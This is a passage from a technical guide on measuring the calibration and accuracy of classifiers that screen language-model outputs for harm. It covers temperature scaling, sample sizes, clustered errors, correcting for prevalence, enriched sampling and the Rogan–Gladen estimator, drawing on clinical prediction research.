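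*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) includes newer guards. It compares 12 existing guards with the team's own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable the text would be if it were harmful and if it were harmless, then turns the ratio into a score. The table gives averages over several datasets for five of the 13 guards. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the guard gave to the correct label.

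| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 0.94 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 0.93 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 0.93 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 0.87 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 0.84 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks outputs best but has the highest ECE of these five, and Llama Guard 4 is worse calibrated than its predecessor. Llama Guard 4's ECE is unremarkable, but its log loss is higher than 0.69, which is what a program would get by giving every output a score of 0.5. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A harmful output with a score of 0.00001 adds as much to the total as nearly 17 outputs with a score of 0.5.

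The averages hide large differences between datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another. LLaDA-Guard has the best average, but several older guards beat it on individual datasets. A guard's calibration therefore depends on the kind of data it is used on, so an evaluator cannot take it from a published table.

Some of the measured error comes from the labels. If raters mislabel 5% of a test set, a perfect classifier with 99% confidence will seem right only about 95% of the time, and so look overconfident. In Hu's check of 25 items from Aegis, one of the seven source datasets, two language models agreed with the labels at kappas of only 0.61 and 0.68.

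In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to estimate, from the first few steps of a response, the probability that the rest will turn out unsafe. To get a target for each prefix, they had the model continue it 16 times and calculated the share of unsafe continuations. They tested the guard on three models from 2024 and 2025, using prompts from three datasets, and compared it with 13 other methods, including Qwen3Guard. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B, the guard's ECE after ten steps was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best alternative.

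The comparison favours ProbGuard, which trained on this kind of target. Most of the other guards were built to classify the text they are given rather than predict how it will continue. The target also depends on another model's labels for the continuations. In a check against the dataset's labels, that model wrongly called 5.8% of safe responses unsafe, so the target for a prefix that never leads to harm would average about 6% instead of 0. ProbGuard may be well calibrated to these labels, but an operator interested in a risk of 1 in 1,000 would need far more accurate ones.

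None of these studies measured the calibration of a flagship general model from late 2026, so an evaluator who uses one as a judge has to test its calibration.

### Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration

Temperature scaling is the most common correction for overconfidence. A language model computes a number for each possible verdict word, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T* before the conversion. With two possible verdicts, this amounts to:

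logit(new score) = logit(old score) / T

A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 6, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.76. The evaluator chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases, then checks the result on other labelled cases.

Logistic recalibration is nearly the same as what machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. The evaluator fits both *a* and *b* in the recalibration equation, then replaces each score with the probability from the equation. Temperature scaling is the special case in which *a* is 0 and *b* is 1/*T*.

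In Hu's tests, the best temperatures for the six general models were between 2.7 and 9.0, equivalent to slopes between 0.37 and 0.11, which are far lower than in most clinical examples. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral 7B improved the most, with its ECE falling from 0.198 to 0.035.

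Temperature scaling improved Llama 3.1 only from 0.368 to 0.118, probably because it has no intercept. It leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so no verdict changes, and if a model flags 85% of benign items, those items still score above 0.5. Logistic recalibration adds an intercept, which can lower all the scores.

Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains when they fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on others. The table compares the ECEs from this approach with those from fitting the temperature on 100 cases from WildGuardMix's own training data. Both were tested on responses from WildGuardMix, a dataset of conversations.

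| Guard | No scaling | Temperature from another dataset | Temperature from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Calibration got worse for two of the three guards when they used a temperature fitted on other data, so the cases used for recalibration should resemble those in deployment. Hu's temperatures suit a benchmark in which half the items are harmful. An operator whose users rarely produce harmful outputs would also have to adjust the scores for the lower prevalence of harm.

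Recalibration also applies to only one version of the prompt. In Hu's benchmark, models answer "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it unflagged. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo 2 went from missing 80% of the harmful items in one dataset to flagging 73% of the benign ones. A temperature or intercept fitted before such a change would be useless afterward.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled cases. The evaluator gives the guard a meaningless input, such as "N/A" or a space, and rescales the guard's probabilities to cancel any bias toward one verdict. *UniGuard* (2026) uses this method and temperature scaling as baselines for confidence calibration. In Liu and colleagues' tests, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised it on responses for seven of nine. The average ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated guard on responses,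 rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than logistic recalibration. It replaces the scores with the values of a non-decreasing step function fitted to the labelled cases. If all the labelled cases on the lowest step happen to be harmless, every output there gets a score of exactly 0, which treats it as certainly harmless on the basis of a small sample. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared the methods on 15 datasets, using a tree-based classifier rather than a guard. By the paper's own measure of risky confidence, 11 datasets had a problem after isotonic regression, compared with 6 before any correction and 3 after Platt scaling. When there are few harmful cases, logistic recalibration is safer.

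Recalibration does not improve a classifier's ranking of outputs. Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration apply the same increasing function to every score, as long as *b* is positive, so they keep the outputs in the same order. The AUROC stays the same, and so does the sensitivity achievable at any given false alarm rate. Recalibrating ADNEX moved its calibration curve closer to the diagonal but left its AUROC at 0.91. A classifier that cannot tell a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon still cannot do so after recalibration, though its scores may then reflect that uncertainty.

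One confidence measure can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking. In Hu's tests, the confidence that models stated in words was better calibrated than their word probabilities for all six general models, but it was worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes.

### Whether a fixed threshold makes calibration unnecessary

Many operators use a classifier only to block outputs above one threshold. They have little need for calibrated scores if they chose the threshold by measuring sensitivity and the false alarm rate on suitable labelled outputs. Recalibrating the scores and moving the threshold to match would leave both measures unchanged, so a poor expected calibration error (ECE) would not be a reason to reject the classifier.

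Calibration becomes necessary when the threshold stands for a probability. An operator might decide that any output with at least a 10% chance of being harmful should get a human check, because missing a harmful output is about nine times as bad as checking a harmless one. If the scores are too low in the way ADNEX's were, the classifier will send outputs for review only when their real risk reaches about 20%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that miscalibration at the threshold can make a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The operator should look at the part of the calibration plot around the threshold, because errors elsewhere don't change the decision. An output scored 0.90 or 0.99 is reviewed either way.

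An operator may also want to move the threshold later, which requires scores with many different values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that gives its verdict in one step with one that reasons first. The one-step guard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, leaving hardly any other useful threshold. Recalibration cannot fix this because it cannot separate outputs that have the same score.

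Sending uncertain cases to a person does not always require calibration either. When Na's one-step guard handed off the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na credits this to calibration, but Hu's analysis suggests that it came from how the guard ranked cases by confidence. Temperature scaling does not change which cases are in the least confident half, so it cannot change the error rate on the other half. Handing off the least confident half cut the error rate on the remaining items from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2, although OLMo 2 had the lower ECE.

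Calibration matters more when an operator combines several classifiers. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* describes a cascade in which a small guard checks every input and passes uncertain ones to a larger, more expensive guard. It tests 18 guards and recalibrates their scores to decide which inputs to pass on. A rule such as "pass on anything below 80% confidence" means the same thing for every guard only if their scores are calibrated.

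An operator can estimate the number of harmful outputs in a day's traffic, without labelling any, by adding up the scores. This use requires the most accurate calibration. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a million outputs contain about 1,000 harmful ones. If the scores are 0.001 too high on average, the estimate doubles to about 2,000.

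## How many labelled outputs a test needs

The classifier in the running example flagged 180 of the 200 harmful outputs in its test set, a sensitivity of 90%. Another 200 harmful outputs from the same source might have given 87% or 92%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

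### Intervals for sensitivity and AUROC

Sensitivity is a share of the harmful outputs, so its standard error depends on their number, *n*:

SE = √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n)

The formula does not include the number of harmless outputs. The table shows the intervals at different test sizes for a classifier that catches 90% of harmful outputs.

| Harmful outputs | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% interval for the miss rate |
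|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 3% to 30% |
| 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% | 5% to 20% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 7% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 8% to 12% |

With 60 harmful outputs, an evaluator cannot tell whether the classifier misses one in 20 of them or one in five. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the miss rate takes about four times as many harmful outputs.

Adding harmless outputs improves only the estimate of specificity. With the 800 in the running example, the estimated false alarm rate ranges from 1.2% to 3.2%, so an operator screening a million outputs a day would get between 12,000 and 32,000 false alarms. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 15,000 harmless outputs.

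The simplest interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals of this kind that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a classifier catches everything, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width at all. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table uses:

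(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured proportion and *z* is 1.96.

For planning, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, rearrange the simple formula to give the total number of cases:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

If the expected sensitivity is 90%, a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide (a standard error of 0.0255) requires about 138 harmful outputs, or 692 outputs in total if 20% of the test set is harmful. The formula is less reliable when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. In one of Whittle and colleagues' examples, the expected sensitivity is 98.8% and the formula gives a sample size of only 19 patients with the outcome. Even if the model identified all 19, the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues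 warn about small samples and extreme proportions, and they expect other measures to require a larger sample anyway.

The AUROC also depends mainly on the smaller group. For an AUROC of *C*, a total of *N* cases and a prevalence of *φ*, a common approximation is:

SE(C) = √(C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − C)/(2 − C) + (N/2 − 1)C/(1 + C)] / (N²φ(1 − φ)))

With 200 harmful and 800 harmless outputs, an AUROC of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 0.97. With 60 harmful and 940 harmless outputs, the interval is 0.92 to 0.98. Keeping the 60 harmful outputs and increasing the harmless ones from 940 to 60,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.0150 to 0.0146.

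This interval can also shrink to a single point. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) cites a study that tested a model on data with only one outcome event and reported a c statistic of 1.00 with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

### When a test finds no misses

A classifier that misses 5% of harmful outputs has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of catching 60 out of 60. A perfect result on 60 harmful outputs is therefore still compatible with a miss rate near 5%. The general version is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side.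 The upper end of the Wilson interval, which splits it between both sides, is 6% for 60 cases.)

To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful outputs, an evaluator would need to test it on 300 of them and find no misses. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take 3,000. In Hu's benchmark, five of the six general models missed none of the 100 harmful prompts from XSTest, a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming. Each of those five models could still miss up to 3% of such harmful prompts.

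Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups such as age bands. An evaluator can apply it to types of harm. If the 60 harmful outputs cover six types equally, a perfect result leaves a possible miss rate of 26% for each type. (With only ten cases, the equation gives a more accurate answer than 3/*n*.)

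*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a classifier test that finds no misses, because labelling more outputs does not correct errors that the raters share with the classifier.

### Four targets for a clinical test

An evaluator may want to measure more than sensitivity. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), gives a method for calculating the sample size of an external validation study, which tests a finished model on new data. The researcher sets a maximum width for the confidence interval of each of four measures, calculates the sample size needed for each, and uses the largest. Building a model requires a separate sample size calculation.

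The first measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, *O/E*. Its standard error is on a logarithmic scale:

SE(ln(O/E)) = √((1 − φ) / (Nφ))

When harm is rare, this is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful cases.

The second is the calibration slope. For a well-calibrated model, their formula simplifies to:

SE(slope) = 1 / √(N × A × V)

*A* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the predicted probabilities. *V* is the variance of their logits, weighted by *p*(1 − *p*). A test needs fewer cases when the model's predictions are widely spread, just as a line is easier to fit through points that are far apart.

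The third is the c statistic, with the standard error given above for the AUROC. The fourth is net benefit at a chosen threshold *t*, which is the number of true positives minus false positives weighted by their relative harm, as a share of all cases. Riley and colleagues divide it by the prevalence to get a standardised net benefit with a maximum of 1. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, its standard error is:

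SE = √([Se(1 − Se)/φ + w²Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − φ) + w²(1 − Sp)²/(φ(1 − φ))] / N)

where w = ((1 − φ)/φ) × (t/(1 − t)).

Riley and colleagues' worked example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will die or need ventilation or critical care. Its developers used data from 66,705 patients, but the model needed a new test after vaccines were introduced. Riley and colleagues assumed that the model was well calibrated, with a c statistic of 0.77, and that 43% of patients would deteriorate.

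| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, 30% threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. (A table in Whittle and colleagues gives 278 instead of 407 in the last row, which is close to what the formula gives, but the total is the same either way.)

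The calibration slope determines the total here, as it often does. To show why calibration needs so many patients, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated, but the calibration curves still scattered widely around the diagonal. The observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. A researcher with only one of these studies could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

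With 949 patients, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Narrowing the target interval for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and reduce the difference only to 5 to 10 points. Riley and colleagues consider this hard to justify.

The method is partly circular, because the researcher has to assume the performance that the study is meant to measure. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), including Riley, replace each assumed value with a range of plausible ones. The researcher can then choose a sample that has, say, a 90% chance of meeting the target, whereas the original method meets it only on average. They also calculate how much a larger study would improve the decision about whether to use the model. For a covid-19 deterioration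 model, basing the sample size on that decision required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. An evaluator who only has to accept or reject a classifier may likewise need fewer labels than one who wants to read its scores as probabilities.

### The older rules of 100 and 200 events

Before these formulas, researchers relied on fixed minimum numbers of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman drew samples containing 5 to 1,000 events each from the records of more than two million British patients and tested six risk models on them. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Many studies have fewer than 100. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which this was true of 79% of covid-19 validation studies.

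The rule works fairly well for discrimination. In *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) calculate that a c statistic interval about 0.1 wide requires 60 to 170 events when the c statistic is between 0.64 and 0.85 and prevalence is between 5% and 30%. The rule works less well for calibration. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. Narrowing it to 0.2 took 531 events among 2,430 patients, whereas 85 events were enough for a c statistic interval 0.1 wide.

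In the covid-19 example, the calibration curves would spread over 20 to 25 percentage points with 100 events, and over 15 to 20 with 200. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman tested six models, and even 1,000 events were too few to show fully how much one of them overestimated high risks in women.

The running example's test set, with 200 harmful outputs and 800 harmless ones, meets the stricter version of the rule. It is large enough to give a useful estimate of AUROC and a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the classifier predicted exactly the right number of harmful outputs, the interval for its observed-to-expected ratio would run from 0.88 to 1.13.

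### One harmful output in 1,000

Covid-19 researchers could find 408 events among 949 patients because 43% of the patients deteriorated. In the running example's deployment, only 0.1% of outputs are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one harmful output on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. To find 200 harmful outputs, the evaluator would have to label about 200,000. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 1,700 hours of work, or twice that if two people label every output.

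Measuring calibration in deployment also takes many labelled outputs. The quantity *A* in the formula for the calibration slope cannot exceed the prevalence, so here it is at most 0.001. If the weighted variance *V* were 4, an interval 0.3 wide would require at least 43,000 randomly sampled outputs.

Evaluators avoid most of this labelling by enriching the test set with harmful outputs and correcting the results for the real prevalence. Enrichment reduces the number of harmless outputs that people have to read to find the harmful ones, but measuring sensitivity still requires the same number of harmful outputs.

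### Many outputs from one prompt

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Debray and colleagues point out that patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other because they receive similar care. Outputs from the same prompt are also alike, so a classifier that misses one will probably miss others.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. For clusters of *m* outputs each, it is:

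design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For sensitivity, a result is whether the classifier caught a harmful output. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases.

Suppose the 200 harmful outputs in the running example came from 20 prompts, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the outputs would count as about 36 independent cases. The interval for a sensitivity of 90% would widen from 85–93% to 76–96%.

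Collecting more outputs from the same prompts would barely help. Doubling the outputs to 400 would raise the effective number from 36 to 38, and it could never exceed 40, because at this correlation each prompt counts as at most two independent cases. The evaluator should collect more prompts instead. Running a judge model repeatedly on the same output can make its score less noisy, but it does not add a case.

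In practice, the evaluator can estimate the effect from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The *s* values are the individual results (1 for a catch and 0 for a miss), *s̄* is their average, and the sum covers each pair in both orders. The added term is positive if the classifier tends to catch or miss whole clusters.

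Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks of general ability. The square of their ratio is the design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ simple SE | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 |

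DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent questions would. The effect of clustering varies too much between benchmarks for an evaluator to reuse a value from another test. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that accounts for clusters when comparing language model evaluations. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals when there were few clusters, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

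### Stable rankings and uncertain rates

Hu reports that about 100 items per benchmark are enough to rank models in Safety-Flag, which seems to contradict the larger numbers above. Hu repeatedly drew smaller sets from the roughly 200 items in each of the seven benchmarks and ranked five general models by macro-F1. The order matched the full ranking in 92% of draws with 50 items per benchmark and in all draws with 100.

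The models' macro-F1 scores ranged widely, from 0.44 to 0.82, and 100 items per benchmark means 700 items in total. The smaller sets also came from the same items as the full ranking, so they match it more often than new items would. The top two models had accuracies of 82.7% and 79.5%. If those were their true accuracies and their errors were independent, they would swap places in about 6% of tests with 700 new items. The ranking by expected calibration error was less stable and did not fully match the original even with 150 items per benchmark.

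Comparing models on the same items also takes fewer cases than measuring either model precisely. A difficult set of items lowers both scores, so much of the luck in choosing items cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the models on each item. If two models' results are equally variable and correlate at 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the estimated difference.

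Guards that perform similarly are still hard to tell apart. Suppose that, of the 200 harmful outputs, a second guard catches ten that the first misses, but misses six that the first catches. Its sensitivity is 2 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 points.

A stable ranking also gives little information about how many harmful outputs a model misses. In Hu's results, Qwen2.5 7B missed 27% of the roughly 100 harmful prompts from WildGuard, which gives an interval from 19% to 36%. With half as many harmful prompts, the interval would run from 17% to 41%. An evaluator choosing between models may accept that uncertainty, but an operator who has promised to miss no more than 20% cannot tell whether the model complies.

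Rates can also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample does not fix. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by their rate of harmful responses, using 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The rankings mostly agreed (average rank correlation 0.89), and the safest and least safe models hardly ever changed places with the others. But on 100 copyright requests, the measured rate varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the judge's prompt. Testing more requests would have made each rate more precise, but would not have shown which one was right.

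## Correcting the results when harmful outputs are rare

In the running example, one output in five was harmful in the enriched test set, compared with one in 1,000 in deployment. Even if the classifier keeps its sensitivity of 90% and its specificity of 98%, most of its flags will be wrong at this lower prevalence.

### Positive predictive value in deployment

Of a million deployed outputs, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also flags 2% of the harmless outputs, or 19,980 of 999,000. Only 4.3% of its 20,880 flags are correct, compared with 92% on the test set. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm false alarms cause.

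Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value for any prevalence *φ*, writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

PPV = Se × φ / (Se × φ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − φ))

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × Se / (1 − Sp)

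For this classifier, the last factor, called the positive likelihood ratio, is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 45 at any prevalence, but the resulting odds are still small if the starting odds were tiny.

| Prevalence | Odds of harm before a flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (test set) | 1 to 4 | 92% |
| 10% (training data) | 1 to 9 | 83% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 31% |
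| 0.1% (deployment) | 1 to 999 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.45% |

Catching more harmful outputs would hardly raise the positive predictive value in deployment, which would reach only 4.8% even with perfect sensitivity. For half of the flagged outputs to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) makes the same calculation for language models that judge the work of AI agents in electronic health records. The test had 416 faulty runs and 193 correct ones, so more than 95% of the strongest judge's warnings were right. That share would fall to 63% if 5% of runs were faulty, and to 25% if 1% were.

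### Adjusting scores for the real prevalence

A score calibrated on the enriched test set is far too high for deployment. Bayes' rule applies to each score just as it does to a flag. The odds of harm at a given score are the odds of harm overall, multiplied by how much more often harmful outputs receive that score than harmless ones do. If only the prevalence changes, the second factor stays the same, so:

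new odds = old odds × [φ_new / (1 − φ_new)] / [φ_old / (1 − φ_old)]

A calibrated score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm are 0.25 in the test set and 1/999 in deployment, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001001 / 0.25 = 0.036, or a probability of about 3.5%. The correction subtracts 5.5 from every score on the logit scale and, like other recalibration, leaves the AUROC unchanged. An operator who wants to review every output with at least a 10% chance of being harmful would have to set the threshold at 0.965 on the test set's scale.

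The old prevalence in the formula has to be the prevalence for which the scores are calibrated. In the running example, 10% of the training data was harmful. If the evaluator never recalibrated the classifier on the test set, the old prevalence is 10%, and a score of 0.90 is corrected to 7.5% instead of 3.5%.

The correction assumes that harmful and harmless outputs each have the same distribution of scores in deployment as in the test set. Filling the test set with blatant harm breaks this assumption, because the harmful outputs in deployment will be harder to recognise. A change in what users ask can also break it. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer's false alarm rate was 2.6% for responses to one kind of prompt and 33.3% for another, although each rate came from fewer than 40 responses.

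The rarity of harm makes the assumption easy to check for specificity, though not for sensitivity. Because 99.9% of deployed outputs are harmless, the share that the classifier flags is almost the same as its false alarm rate. If an operator expected the classifier to flag 2% of traffic and it flags 5%, they know without labelling anything that either specificity has fallen or harm is much more common than they thought.

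### Enriched samples with known weights

An evaluator with access to deployment logs can enrich a sample and still draw conclusions about deployment by using the same inverse weighting that corrects for partial verification. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups and samples each group at a different rate. Suppose the evaluator can label 10,000 of the million outputs and takes 3,000 of those from the flagged outputs.

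| | Outputs | Labelled | Weight | Harmful outputs found, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,880 | 3,000 | 6.96 | 129 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 979,120 | 7,000 | 139.9 | 0.7 | 100 |

A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 harmful outputs, while this sample contains about 130. This sample gives a precise positive predictive value and a useful estimate of prevalence. Its estimate of sensitivity is poor because it again depends on very few misses. The estimate would be 100% if the sample contained no misses (as in about half of all such samples), 87% if it contained one and 76% if it contained two.

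Sampling heavily just below the threshold helps if most misses are there. But suppose the evaluator also labels 5,000 of the roughly 960,000 lowest-scoring outputs and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, that group could still contain about 575 harmful outputs, more than half as many as the classifier catches.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score gives every viewed item some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and weighting corrects for the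 uneven selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

In this design, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Too much enrichment also reduces precision. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violating items in the simulated sample to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few extremely large weights dominated every estimate.

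### Synthetic harmful cases

Some harms are so rare that even enriched sampling finds too few examples, so researchers make their own. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of clinical tasks (137 by AI agents and 56 scripted from reference solutions), copied them and put one fault into each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. The faults are known in advance, so nobody has to label the copies. Comparing each copy with its original also shows whether a judge detects the fault or just flags many runs. Judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell the faulty copies from the originals.

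Synthetic cases can measure sensitivity to a particular kind of fault, but they have no chance of being sampled from real traffic, so weighting cannot make them yield an estimate for deployment. The natural mix of faults may be quite different. Ghafouri's 416 synthetic faults covered eight types. A rule-based checker flagged nine of 587 unmodified runs that had passed the benchmark's own grader, and all nine had the same fault. The agent had rightly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified its decision. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity separately for each type of synthetic harm and exclude these cases from any overall rate.

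### How rarity magnifies labelling mistakes

In the enriched test set, mislabelling 1% of the harmless outputs lowered a perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity to 96%. In a random sample of 100,000 deployed outputs, the same error rate lowers it to 9%. The sample contains 100 harmful outputs and 99,900 harmless ones, and the raters mistakenly label 999 of the harmless ones harmful. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 that really are harmful, so it appears to catch 100 of 1,099.

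The classifier in the running example would look slightly better than the perfect one. It catches 90 of the harmful outputs and, by chance, flags about 20 of the 999 mislabelled outputs, so its apparent sensitivity is 10%.

When harmful outputs are rare, overlooking some of them distorts the measured prevalence much less than wrongly flagging the same share of harmless outputs. If the raters overlook a tenth of the harmful outputs, the measured prevalence falls by a tenth. But Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false positives as true positives, which nearly doubles the measured prevalence. They therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

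A fairly easy remedy is to have a second rater check every output labelled harmful, which would take 1,099 extra labels in the sample of 100,000. If the second rater also mislabelled 1% of harmless outputs, independently of the first, only about 10 harmless outputs would still be labelled harmful, and the perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity would rise to 91%. The second rater has to check all the outputs labelled harmful, whether or not the classifier flagged them, or the check will favour the classifier.

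In practice, the errors will not be independent. Dobi and colleagues found that their labeller's false positives were rarely innocuous and usually fell close to the policy's boundary, where a second rater is also likely to make mistakes. A more detailed definition of harm may help more than adding a third rater.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The share of outputs that a classifier flags is a misleading estimate for an operator who wants to know how much of the traffic is harmful without labelling it. On the enriched test set, the classifier flagged 19.6% of outputs when 20% were harmful, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. In deployment, it flags 2.088% when 0.1% are harmful, which overestimates the harmful share by a factor of 21.

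Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Flagged outputs are either harmful ones that the classifier caught or harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = Se × φ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − φ)

Solving for the prevalence gives their estimator:

φ = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

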